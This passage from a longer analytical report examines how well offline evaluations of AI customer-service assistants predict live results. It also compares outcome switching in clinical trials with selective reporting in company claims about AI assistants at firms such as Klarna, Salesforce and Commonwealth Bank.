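More relevant evidence comes from Nubank, where Gupta and colleagues tested about ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions with lower failure rates in offline tests had higher tNPS and self-service rates with real customers. Compared with the original, the two best versions cut the offline failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and raised tNPS by up to 37 points. Another version, which hardly improved offline, had little effect on tNPS. Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline improvements reliably predict live ones.

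The pattern is encouraging, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Ten versions are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Even if the correlation among them were 0.8, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95.

Nubank also measured every version against the same original version, which could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a human. Later versions built on earlier ones by adding procedures and tools, so their results include the benefit of earlier changes. Cumulative gains on a proxy and on the real outcome can be closely related even when the gains from individual changes aren't, as an invented example shows.

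| Version | Offline gain over the original | tNPS gain over the original | Offline gain over the previous version | tNPS gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | | |
| A | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 24 | 8 | 2 |

The correlation between the gains over the original is 0.91. But from one version to the next, large rises in the offline score came with small rises in tNPS, and small rises came with large ones. A team choosing between two successors to version D would do badly by picking the one with the larger offline gain. Nubank's results may not contain a pattern like this, but a comparison with the original can't rule it out.

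A third weakness is that Nubank used the offline scores to exclude unpromising versions before the live test, so we can't tell from the data whether customers would have liked any of them. Such screening usually weakens a correlation, because it narrows the range of offline scores. But Schultzberg shows that it can also distort the correction for measurement error, so that a true R² of 0.6 is estimated as 1.

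Whether live metrics track user benefit is a separate question. If tNPS and the self-service rate both tracked it closely, changes that greatly raised one should usually greatly raise the other. Gupta and colleagues report both metrics for five agents.

| Agent | Self-service gain (percentage points) | tNPS gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | 29 | 37 |
| Debt management | 2.9 | 40 |
| Credit limit | 7.5 | 4.5 |
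| Card management | 4.8 | 38.3 |
| Product explanation | −1.5 | 12.3 |

By our own calculations, not Nubank's, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.33, or about −0.05 without card delivery. With only five agents, the interval for the first figure runs from about −0.8 to 0.9, so the two metrics might still be closely related. But the data give no reason to believe that they are, and an offline score that predicts one may not predict the other.

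A later Nubank experiment showed a clearer difference between the two metrics. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used simulated customers to compare 29 configurations of the card management agent in over 16,000 conversations. They chose an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to replace GPT-5.2 and then ran an A/B test. The self-service rate rose by 8.82 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.95 to 9.69). The change in tNPS, −1.21 points (interval −3.97 to 1.55), was not statistically significant.

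There are at least two explanations. The new model may have solved problems that previously went to a human, and solved them about as well. Or it may have kept more customers from reaching a human without solving more problems, and those customers may not have known their problems were unsolved when they answered the survey. Checking the state of customers' cards a few weeks later would help distinguish the two.

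The offline scores hadn't given a clear prediction either. In simulated conversations, the new model left fewer requests incomplete than GPT-5.2 (22.6% against 37.6%), but failed far more often to look up the delivery status properly (35.2% against 2.4%). Alcobaça and colleagues reduced the lookup failures by improving the prompt before the live test. They sensibly treated the mixed offline results as grounds for an A/B test rather than a replacement for one.

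Simulated customers are another proxy that needs validating. Alcobaça and colleagues applied the same AI judges to simulated and real conversations with four earlier versions of the card delivery agent. The average scores had a correlation of 0.74, but with only four versions, the confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. It could still be good enough to catch serious faults, such as an agent failing to use its tools, even if it is too imprecise to rank two similar agents.

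### Meta's audit of a frozen predictor

The strongest test of an offline score so far comes from Meta. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor of how changes to a conversational assistant affect user engagement. A classifier reads the assistant's replies to 4,832 fixed cases and estimates how likely each user would be to return within six hours. A formula then combines the change in this score with a few other facts about the new version, such as whether its underlying model is in a higher or lower capability tier, to predict the change in engagement over seven days.

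Li and colleagues froze the formula and then applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. They completed the offline tests before any user saw the new versions, so the experiments' results couldn't influence the predictions. This avoids much of the doubt about Nubank's evidence, since Nubank used the same versions to develop the method and to demonstrate it.

The predictor said 75 times that engagement would rise or fall. In 58 of these cases, the experiment found a significant effect in the predicted direction. The other 17 experiments found no significant effect, so none found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The experiments found 68 significant effects in total, of which the predictor missed 10. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of significant effects it found, was 2 × 58 ÷ (75 + 68) = 81.1%.

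This average conceals a large difference between two kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | Number | F1, full predictor | F1, classifier alone | Wrong-direction calls, classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the same tier | 78 | 66.7% | 63.0% | 0 |
| Models in different tiers | 35 | 97.1% | 3.0% | 31 |
| All | 113 | 81.1% | 34.3% | 31 |

When the models came from different tiers, the classifier alone almost always predicted the wrong direction, and the tier information in the formula corrected it. In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, a version using only the tiers scored 97.8%, compared with 77.2% for the full predictor, although it used the full predictor's margins of error. Much of the headline result therefore comes from knowing which model is more capable. Meta mainly wants to use the predictor to compare training checkpoints or system prompts, where both versions usually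 belong to the same tier. For those decisions, the 66.7% figure is more relevant, and the full predictor's advantage over the classifier alone could be due to chance.

Even if the 75 calls were independent, seeing none in the wrong direction would also be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The rate could be higher because the calls aren't independent: many comparisons share a control group, and one experiment supplied 36 of the 113 comparisons. Li and colleagues also chose how to analyse the results, including the division by tier, after they knew the outcomes.

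Even so, the predictor did much better than Meta's existing tools. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, its F1 score was 72.4%. The best of Meta's five other offline evaluators scored 46.7%, and the worst made no correct predictions. A company can evidently rely on an offline evaluator for some time without knowing that its scores have almost no connection to live results.

The audit tests only the link between an offline score and a live metric. Li and colleagues write that "Engagement is not user welfare" and advise against using the predictor to decide launches. They note that the classifier treats every return visit alike, whether or not the assistant helped. If someone comes back within six hours because the first answer was wrong, Meta's classifier counts the visit as a success, while a customer service department would record it as a repeat contact, a sign of failure.

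## Outcome switching in clinical trials

A company that decides what to report after seeing the results can mislead readers, even if its measures are precisely defined and valid. Medical researchers have studied this problem in clinical trials, where they can often check for it using dated public records. Before a trial begins, researchers should name a primary outcome, on which their main conclusion will rest, and any secondary outcomes. Outcome switching means departing from this plan without saying so, by dropping, adding, promoting or redefining outcomes.

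### The forms of switching

Suppose researchers plan a trial of a painkiller. Their primary outcome is average back pain among all patients after 12 weeks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their secondary outcomes are days off work and walking distance.

| Form of switching | What the researchers publish |
|---|---|
| Dropped | Nothing about days off work |
| Added | Sleep quality, as if it had been in the plan |
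| Promoted | Walking distance as the primary outcome, with pain now secondary |
| Redefined in scale | The share of patients whose pain fell by at least 30% |
| Redefined in time point | Pain after 6 weeks |
| Redefined in population | Pain after 12 weeks among patients who took every dose |

Redefinition is the hardest form to notice because the outcome keeps its name. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (2026) lists six elements of a complete definition: the general domain (such as pain), the specific measurement, the metric (such as the final value or the change since the start), any cutoff, whether the result is a number or a category, and the time point. If researchers leave open two options for each of four elements, "pain" could mean 16 different outcomes.

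Changing which patients are analysed can also undo the benefit of randomisation. Patients who take every dose may be healthier or more careful than those who don't, so if the analysis includes only them, the treatment and control groups may no longer be alike.

### Why true numbers can mislead

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, which means that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatment had no effect. The 5% figure applies to a single outcome chosen in advance. If a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

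Half of these lucky results would make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one in its favour is lower.

| Independent outcomes | At least one significant result | At least one in the drug's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

Outcomes in a real trial tend to be related, which reduces these chances. But researchers who can also vary the scale, time point and population have many more results to choose from than outcomes on their list.

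If the researchers publish all ten results, a reader can see that one success in ten is unremarkable. The reader could also require p to be below 0.005, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. If the researchers publish only the successful outcome, the reader cannot make this adjustment, even if every number in the paper is correct.

Selection also exaggerates effect sizes. For a drug with no effect, the best of ten independent results will on average be about 1.5 standard errors better than zero.

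### Registration and how to detect a switch

Checking for a switch requires a dated copy of the original plan. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry in which researchers describe their trials, opened in 2000. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they want to publish in its member journals. The United States and the European Union have since required registration by law for most trials of drugs and devices.

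To detect a switch, a checker looks for a protocol (the full trial plan) dated before the trial began or, if none is public, the registry entry from that time. The checker lists every outcome in it with its time point, searches the paper and its appendices for each one, and then looks for outcomes in the paper that aren't on the list. Finally, the checker sees whether the paper discloses the differences.

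Researchers can edit a trial's registry entry at any time, so comparing a paper with the current entry can miss a switched outcome. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that had compared registry entries with papers. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. The median was 41% in studies that used the outcome registered in advance and 26% in those that used the current entry. We would expect this gap if some researchers edit the registry to match their papers, but the studies covered different trials, so other differences may contribute to it.

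Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, looked for changes to primary outcomes in the version histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 49 trials, researchers added, dropped, promoted or demoted a registered primary outcome after completing the trial but before publishing, when they could have known the results. In another 36, they made such a change after publication.

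The team also compared 292 of the trials with their papers. In 161 (55%), a primary outcome had changed at some point after the trial began, and only two of the papers disclosed this. In 41 trials, the latest entry matched the paper, and the change was visible only in the version history. The 55% includes small changes, such as adding detail to a vague definition. Major changes occurred in 23% of the trials.

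Even a registry entry's full history can't reveal a switch if the original version was vague. Researchers who register only "pain" as their outcome can choose among many measures of pain without contradicting their plan. In the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, a median of 15% of registry entries had an unclear or undefined primary outcome.

Outcome switching also occurs in more recent trials. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found a switched primary outcome in 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 of those 104 gave a justification. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* found a high-impact change to a primary outcome in 26 of 54 trials.

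### COMPare

Most of these studies counted switches years after publication. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) instead tried to correct the record as the papers came out. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. Whenever they found an undisclosed discrepancy, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

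All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. Under CONSORT, researchers should report every prespecified outcome and explain any change made after the trial began. The team found breaches in 58 trials (87%).

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
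| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The researchers running these trials had prespecified 915 outcomes but left 386 of them (42%) out of their papers, 19 primary and 367 secondary. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so. On average, each trial had almost 14 prespecified outcomes. If a treatment had no effect, a trial with 14 independent outcomes would have a 51% chance of at least one significant result.

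The 87% figure is strict, because a trial failed if a single secondary outcome was missing, and Goldacre and colleagues counted each time point as a separate outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) had the more serious problem of an unreported primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues didn't test whether the switches made the treatments look better, so their results measure how often researchers broke the reporting rules, not how much this biased the conclusions.

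Their coding seems to have been accurate. They published every assessment online, where authors and editors had good reason to look for mistakes, and learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### How editors and authors replied

The editors of *Annals* objected that a prespecified outcome can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong", and wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They have a point, since it is better to replace a blood test that proves unreliable halfway through a trial than to keep using it. But CONSORT allows such changes as long as the paper discloses and explains them, and Goldacre and colleagues counted every disclosed change as correct reporting. They also added two outcomes at the end of their own study and disclosed this in the paper.

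The investigators in the PATHWAY-2 trial had a stronger version of this defence. Goldacre and colleagues quote them in a companion paper as saying that they had fixed their outcomes before learning which patients had received which treatment. If so, the results couldn't have influenced their choice. Readers still need to know when the outcomes changed to judge this, and the public record was confusing. Goldacre's team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

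*NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked space to report every secondary outcome. Space is limited in a printed article, and the *NEJM* trials had about 18 secondary outcomes each. However, the papers in the COMPare sample had space to add an average of 5.4 new outcomes without disclosing the change. Researchers could also put the remaining results in an online appendix, which COMPare accepted.

Editors also argued that the discrepancies didn't affect the main results. In emails that Goldacre and colleagues published, *NEJM* editors wrote that they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that required a correction. They may often be right, since the journal's papers correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues accept that not every misreported outcome would change a trial's overall finding. But readers can't tell which switches are harmless unless the paper discloses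 them, and a missing secondary outcome might have revealed a harm.

An *NEJM* editor replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry. Most *NEJM* trials (19) had a public protocol from before the trial, which made this comparison possible, but only 10 of the other 45 trials had one. The comparison also took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial.

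Even journal editors could misjudge whether a paper had reported an outcome. In a hepatitis C trial, one missing outcome was whether the virus was undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. *NEJM* told journalists that the paper did report this, but the table the journal cited gave results for the fourth week of treatment.

Some authors thought it unfair to count several time points as separate outcomes. Results at neighbouring time points are usually similar, so counting a discrepancy at each one makes the bias look larger than it probably is. But the choice of time point can matter a great deal. In the debt collection experiment, the AI caller looked far worse after five days than after thirty.

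Twenty teams of authors replied to the 23 published letters, and eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy. The *BMJ* formally corrected the outcomes of one trial, but no other journal issued a formal correction. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish its letters, by which time many readers would already have read the original papers.

### Whether switching makes treatments look better

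The direction of outcome switches can help distinguish bias from carelessness, which would add errors without favouring the treatment. Jones and colleagues found eight studies that had examined this. In the median study, 50% of changes to primary outcomes favoured a statistically significant result. This is probably an underestimate, because researchers in many trials never published the original outcome's result, so nobody could tell whether the switch favoured significance.

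In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) compared the size of the effects reported in trials that had changed a primary outcome and trials that had not. Of 389 trials, 130 (33%) had made a change. Among the 338 trials with usable data, odds ratios were on average 16% lower (95% confidence interval 4% to 27%) in those with a change, meaning a larger reported benefit.

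The trials with changed outcomes also differed in other ways. For example, 30% of them didn't analyse all patients in their assigned groups, or didn't make clear whether they had, compared with 18% of the others. Adjusting for such differences left the gap at 19%. But when Chen and colleagues excluded trials with more than two treatment groups, the gap shrank to 4% and was no longer significant. Switching may well exaggerate benefits, but this comparison can't reliably show by how much.

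### Heart trials before and after registration

If researchers had often chosen their outcomes after seeing the results, positive findings should have become rarer once trial registration made this harder. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for such a change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

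None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Other things changed around 2000 too, and Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations:

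- Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective existing ones, which are harder to beat. But 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier trials.
- Industry involvement is an unlikely cause. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely.
- Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule this out.
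- The NHLBI had become more closely involved in designing and running its trials, which may have made them more rigorous.

A rough sorting of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list suggests that the use of surrogates explains little of the fall, even though more of the earlier trials relied on measures such as blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries.

| Primary outcome | Positive before 2000 | Positive from 2000 |
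|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Surrogates | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

If the later trials had succeeded as often as earlier trials with the same type of outcome, about 52% would have been positive.

The dates also weaken the case that registration caused the fall. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so their researchers could not have used ClinicalTrials.gov when planning began. They registered the trials before publication, but some may have done so after data collection had started. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish the cause. Stricter reporting probably contributed, but its effect can't be separated from those of better care and closer supervision in this study.

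### Registered cohort studies

When researchers can't randomise patients, they can run a cohort study, which compares people who received a treatment with people who didn't. Cohort studies are more like a company's comparison of its service before and after a launch than randomised trials are. They also give researchers more opportunity to select outcomes, because the data may already exist when the researchers write their plan.

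*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, a study in the *BMJ*, examined 124 cohort studies that researchers had registered within a month of starting. In 60 of them (48%), a primary outcome differed between the registry and the paper, and only two papers explained why.

| Change to a primary outcome | Studies |
|---|---|
| Omitted from the paper | 32 (26%) |
| Demoted to a lesser outcome | 32 (26%) |
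| New outcome introduced | 25 (20%) |
| Promoted from a lesser outcome | 2 (2%) |

Some studies had more than one kind of change. In 57 studies, the changes went beyond omission, so it was possible to see whether they favoured significant results. They did in 44 of these (77%), because the researchers introduced or promoted a significant outcome or demoted a non-significant one.

The chance baseline for this 77% depends on how many of all the original primary outcomes were non-significant. If 60% were, researchers who demoted outcomes at random would appear to favour significance 60% of the time, rather than 50%. The excess over chance is therefore unknown, but carelessness alone does not easily explain the pattern.

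Only 30 of the 124 studies (24%) had fully defined their primary outcomes in the registry. *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions* (Song, Jespersen and colleagues) describes an earlier analysis of 127 such studies, in which researchers most often left out how they would summarise the results within each group, for example as an average or a percentage. Researchers who leave this open can try both and publish whichever looks better, and this would not count as a switch when the published outcome is compared with the registry.

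## Changing and selective outcomes in company claims

A company can drop, add or redefine the measures it uses to judge its AI assistant, just as researchers can change a trial's outcomes, and this can mislead readers in the same way. But companies seldom announce their measures in advance, so outsiders usually can't check a later claim against an original plan.

An outsider can still compare a company's statements over time, but an inconsistency between them is weaker evidence of selective reporting than a departure from a trial's registered plan. A trial ends and has a main report, so an outcome missing from that report needs an explanation. With an assistant that keeps running, the company may stop publishing a figure because the product has changed or because investors are more interested in revenue. A spokesperson answering a journalist may also paraphrase loosely.

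Costs in financial accounts are closer to a prespecified outcome than resolution rates or repeat contacts, which have no fixed place in company reports. Listed companies report their costs under much the same headings each quarter, with the previous year's figure alongside, so a bad number is hard to leave out.

### The choices open to a company

A company makes at least six choices before it publishes a claim about an assistant's performance. Most examples below come from cases described earlier. The costs in the row on periods come from Klarna's 2025 prospectus, as quoted by Fintech Takes (2025), and the row on comparison groups uses the invented handle times from the section on counting.

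| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Nubank's new model raised the self-service rate by 8.8 points | It made no clear difference to tNPS |
| Definition | Fin's example agent resolved 33% of the conversations it was active in | It resolved 50% of those it had an opportunity to answer |
| Time window | A lender's AI caller was 12 points behind human callers after 5 days | It was 0.8 points behind after 30 days |
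| Comparison group | Handle time fell 82%, comparing the assistant's easy chats with all earlier chats | It fell 24%, comparing all chats with all earlier chats |
| Period | Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell 29% from 2022 to 2024 | They fell 15% from 2023 to 2024 |
| Deployments | Nubank's debt management agent raised tNPS by 40 points | Its credit limit agent raised tNPS by 4.5 points |

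With two options for each of six choices, a company could make 2⁶ = 64 different claims about one assistant, and all of them could be true. Many would be closely related, so the company would have fewer than 64 independent chances of a good result, but it would still have many ways to find a flattering claim.

A company with a running service can also choose when to report. Suppose an assistant has no effect on repeat contact, but the monthly figure varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4%. The best of 12 independent months will on average look about 6.5% better than normal. Klarna published its first figures after one month, so it couldn't have picked the best of many, but a launch month may still not be typical of later months.

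### Klarna's figures from 2024 to 2026

Klarna has described its assistant often enough for readers to track individual measures over time. After the February 2024 release, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski discussed the assistant again in a letter to shareholders that August, quoted in Finextra's *Klarna to use AI to halve workforce* (2024). Spokesperson Clare Nordstrom gave figures to CX Dive (2025) in May 2025. On an earnings call that November, Klarna (2025) updated its estimate of how much work the assistant does.

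| Measure | February 2024 | Later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Equivalent to 700 full-time agents | 700 employees (August 2024); 853 full-time jobs (November 2025) |
| Time | Customers resolve errands in under 2 minutes, against 11 before | Average resolution time cut from 11 minutes to 2 (August 2024); response times improved by 82% (May 2025) |
| Repeat contact | 25% fewer repeat inquiries, credited to accuracy | 25% fewer repeat issues, credited to speed (May 2025) |
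| Satisfaction | On par with human agents | The same as human agents (August 2024); steady after the rollout (May 2025) |
| Money | Estimated $40 million improvement in profit in 2024 | Service cost per transaction down 40% in two years (May 2025); $60 million saved (November 2025) |

Nordstrom's 82% figure for "response times" is almost certainly calculated from Klarna's original resolution times, since a fall from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%. Response time usually means how long a customer waits for a reply, whereas resolution time runs until the problem is solved, so a reader who took the new label literally would think that Klarna had measured something else.

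The explanation for the drop in repeat contact changed too. FF News reproduces Klarna's original wording, which attributes the drop to more accurate answers. In Nordstrom's version, customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, "leading to a 25% drop in repeat issues". Both explanations could be partly true, but they need different evidence. An expert review could test whether the answers were more accurate. The speed explanation is doubtful on its own, because Alibaba's AI agent shortened the chats it handled without reducing repeat contact.

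Journalists then reported the same 25% drop in repeat inquiries as other measures. The Decoder described it as a 25% fall in the error rate, and CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off* (2024) presented it as a sign of strong first-contact resolution, the share of problems solved in one contact. If repeat inquiries fell from 20% of contacts to 15%, that would be a 25% drop, but first-contact resolution could have risen by only about 5 percentage points, and the error rate might not have changed. Klarna isn't responsible for these versions, though publishing a definition would have made them less likely.

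### Klarna's return to human agents

In May 2025 Klarna said it was hiring customer service representatives and wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a human. Tech.eu's *Klarna Q1 revenues climb to $700M but losses widen* (2025) reported that Siemiatkowski had told Bloomberg the company would keep using people in customer service. In that interview, he said Klarna had put too much emphasis on cost when organising the service, which had lowered its quality. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that in September he said Klarna had "over indexed", meaning it had relied too much on AI, and had been correcting this for six months.

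In the same month as the hiring announcement, Nordstrom told CX Dive that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, that customers resolved issues in under two minutes, and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. All three figures match the first-month figures from 15 months earlier. The assistant's results may have been that stable, or Nordstrom may have repeated the launch figures. Her phrase "since launch" is consistent with both explanations.

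Klarna also described satisfaction as steady in its results release that month, which is hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's remark about quality. The ratings may have come mostly from simple requests. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that Klarna's AI takes the easy, high-volume questions, and that satisfaction generally doesn't change when a company automates those. If so, quality could have fallen for difficult problems without changing the average much. Siemiatkowski may also have meant an aspect of quality that satisfaction surveys don't measure.

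### What Klarna's costs add

Klarna's cost per transaction fell 40%, from $0.32 in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 in the first quarter of 2025. Klarna launched the assistant in February 2024, so about half of that period came before the launch. PYMNTS's *Klarna Marks 100 Million Customers as Losses Nearly Double* quotes the company as attributing the reduction to AI.

Klarna's transactions are purchases rather than service contacts, so its cost per transaction also falls when customers buy more without asking more questions. A rough calculation suggests that growth in purchases explains much of the fall. Klarna spent $240 million on customer service and operations in 2023, or about $60 million a quarter. At $0.32 each, that implies about 188 million transactions. The $51 million it spent in the first quarter of 2025 implies about 268 million at $0.19 each. Total cost fell by about 15%,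 while transactions rose by about 43%. This assumes that Klarna used the same cost line for both figures and that early 2023 was a typical quarter. Serving many more purchases for less money is still an achievement, but the assistant may account for only part of it.

Klarna's annual costs raise a similar doubt. According to the prospectus figures in Fintech Takes, customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs therefore fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant launched and by $37 million in the year it launched. Fintech Takes concludes that generative AI may have contributed less than people think. That is reasonable, although Klarna may have used up the easier savings by 2024, and costs would then have fallen by less than $37 million without the assistant.

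Klarna's headcount is an even worse measure of the assistant's effect. Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024) reported, alongside the assistant's figures, that headcount fell from about 5,000 positions to 3,800 over 12 months. But Fortune (2024) noted that Klarna outsources customer service work, so many of the human agents the assistant replaced were probably never included in that count.

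Klarna has also given different explanations for the decline. In February 2024 a spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount during 2023. The 2025 prospectus, quoted by Banking Dive (2025), covers a reduction from 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, and attributes it both to a strategic decision to cut headcount and to "leveraging AI in our business". The two accounts are compatible if AI mattered mainly in 2024, but the prospectus doesn't explain the two years separately, and headcount fell by 21% in each.

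### Which measures Klarna kept reporting

In its update for the first quarter of 2024, cited by PYMNTS, Klarna also reported that the assistant had engaged with 4 million customers. From the summer of 2025, the company's results releases present AI mainly through revenue per employee, reported as $1 million for the second quarter of 2025 (Klarna, 2025) and $1.24 million for the fourth (Klarna, 2026). Neither release includes a figure for the assistant's speed, repeat contacts or customer satisfaction. Their absence doesn't indicate that the service got worse, because results releases are mainly for investors and Klarna may have published such figures elsewhere.

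The main update on the assistant itself was the November 2025 estimate that it did the work of 853 full-time employees. This is 22% more than the original 700, but both figures reflect the volume of work, not its quality. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reported that the figure had risen from 700 "at the beginning of the year", but Klarna had first published the 700 figure in February 2024, so growth over 21 months appeared to have taken less than a year.

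Siemiatkowski put the associated saving at $60 million but didn't say in that statement what period it covered. For the same quarter, Klarna (2025) reported customer service and operations costs of $53 million, up from $44 million a year earlier. These figures can both be correct, because the costs are what Klarna spent, while the saving is relative to what the service would have cost without the assistant, which nobody can observe.

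Klarna's costs continued to rise in 2026, reaching $58 million in the second quarter, up from $51 million a year before (Klarna, 2026). Revenue grew faster, so costs fell from 6.2% to 5.6% of revenue. Newly hired human agents may explain some of the increase, but the accounts combine customer service with other operations.

Klarna probably has better evidence about its service than it publishes. On the November 2025 call, Siemiatkowski said the company inspects 5,000 interactions in detail and conducts more than 200 customer interviews each week. If 1,000 of those interactions were a random sample of service chats, reviewers could estimate the share of problems solved to within about 2.5 percentage points. Siemiatkowski instead said the resulting improvements were expected to be worth $300 million in lifetime transaction margin (revenue minus the costs of processing, funding and bad debts).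 He also reported a net promoter score of 73, but that score covers Klarna as a whole, not its assistant.

Klarna's (2026) third-quarter results, published in November 2026, listed nine financial highlights, which included active consumers and merchants but not customer service. On the same day, Klarna announced a "Klarna AI-assistant" that shops and runs errands for users over WhatsApp and iMessage, in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). A future figure for "the AI assistant" could therefore refer to a different product from the one Klarna described in 2024.

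### Commonwealth Bank's call volumes

Cases like Klarna's reach the news because a well-known company made a large claim or changed course. A company that measured its assistant carefully and found a modest improvement would rarely attract a reporter, and neither would one whose misleading claim nobody checked. The reported cases therefore show how claims can go wrong, but not how often. Nobody has checked company claims about AI as systematically as the COMPare team checked trials.

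In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying call volumes were rising and the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

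Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose, using invented totals, that staff used to take 50,000 calls a week and demand then grew to 55,000. If the bot handled 2,000 of those, staff would have 2,000 fewer calls than without it but 3,000 more than before. The bank's figure would then be a fair estimate of the bot's effect, but a staffing decision depends on how many calls still need a person.

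The published reduction in calls also looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It comes to about 44 calls a week for each job, so each call would have needed about 51 minutes of staff time to fill a 38-hour week. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later or had other reasons for the cuts.

Like other deflection figures, the call count also leaves open whether the bot helped the callers or they gave up and visited a branch.

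### Salesforce's resolution rate

Salesforce has several times published results for the Agentforce assistant that runs on its help site. In February 2025 it reported that the assistant had handled 380,000 conversations since its launch in October 2024, resolving 84% and passing 2% to humans. Tableau's later account, described above, gives over 1 million requests and a resolution rate of nearly 80%.

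If both rates are cumulative and use the same definition, the assistant's resolution rate on the later requests was lower than either headline rate. It resolved about 319,000 of the first 380,000 requests and almost 800,000 of the first million, so it resolved at most about 481,000 of the next 620,000, or 78%. The questions may have become harder as more customers used the assistant, or Salesforce may have changed how it counts. In either case, Salesforce helped readers by publishing the less flattering later figure.

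According to the February figures, 84% of conversations ended in a resolution and 2% went to a human. The other 14%, about 53,000 conversations, did neither. Those customers presumably gave up, found the answer elsewhere or opened a support case separately. A reader who saw only the 2% figure might think that the assistant almost never failed.

In September 2025, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of support workers to other roles and that Agentforce, its AI agent product, had reduced the number of support cases. Tableau, which Salesforce owns, reported only a 5% fall in cases, while support staff fell by about 44%. The two figures may cover different periods, and AI can help the remaining staff work faster. But the fall in cases is too small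 to explain most of the staff reduction unless those cases took far more work than average.

### Presto Automation and the meaning of "without human intervention"

Companies can also change a result by counting work that their own system didn't do. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had misled investors about Presto Voice, its system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but according to the SEC, the vast majority of orders required human intervention. The SEC also found that Presto had not disclosed that another company's technology ran the first units it deployed commercially.

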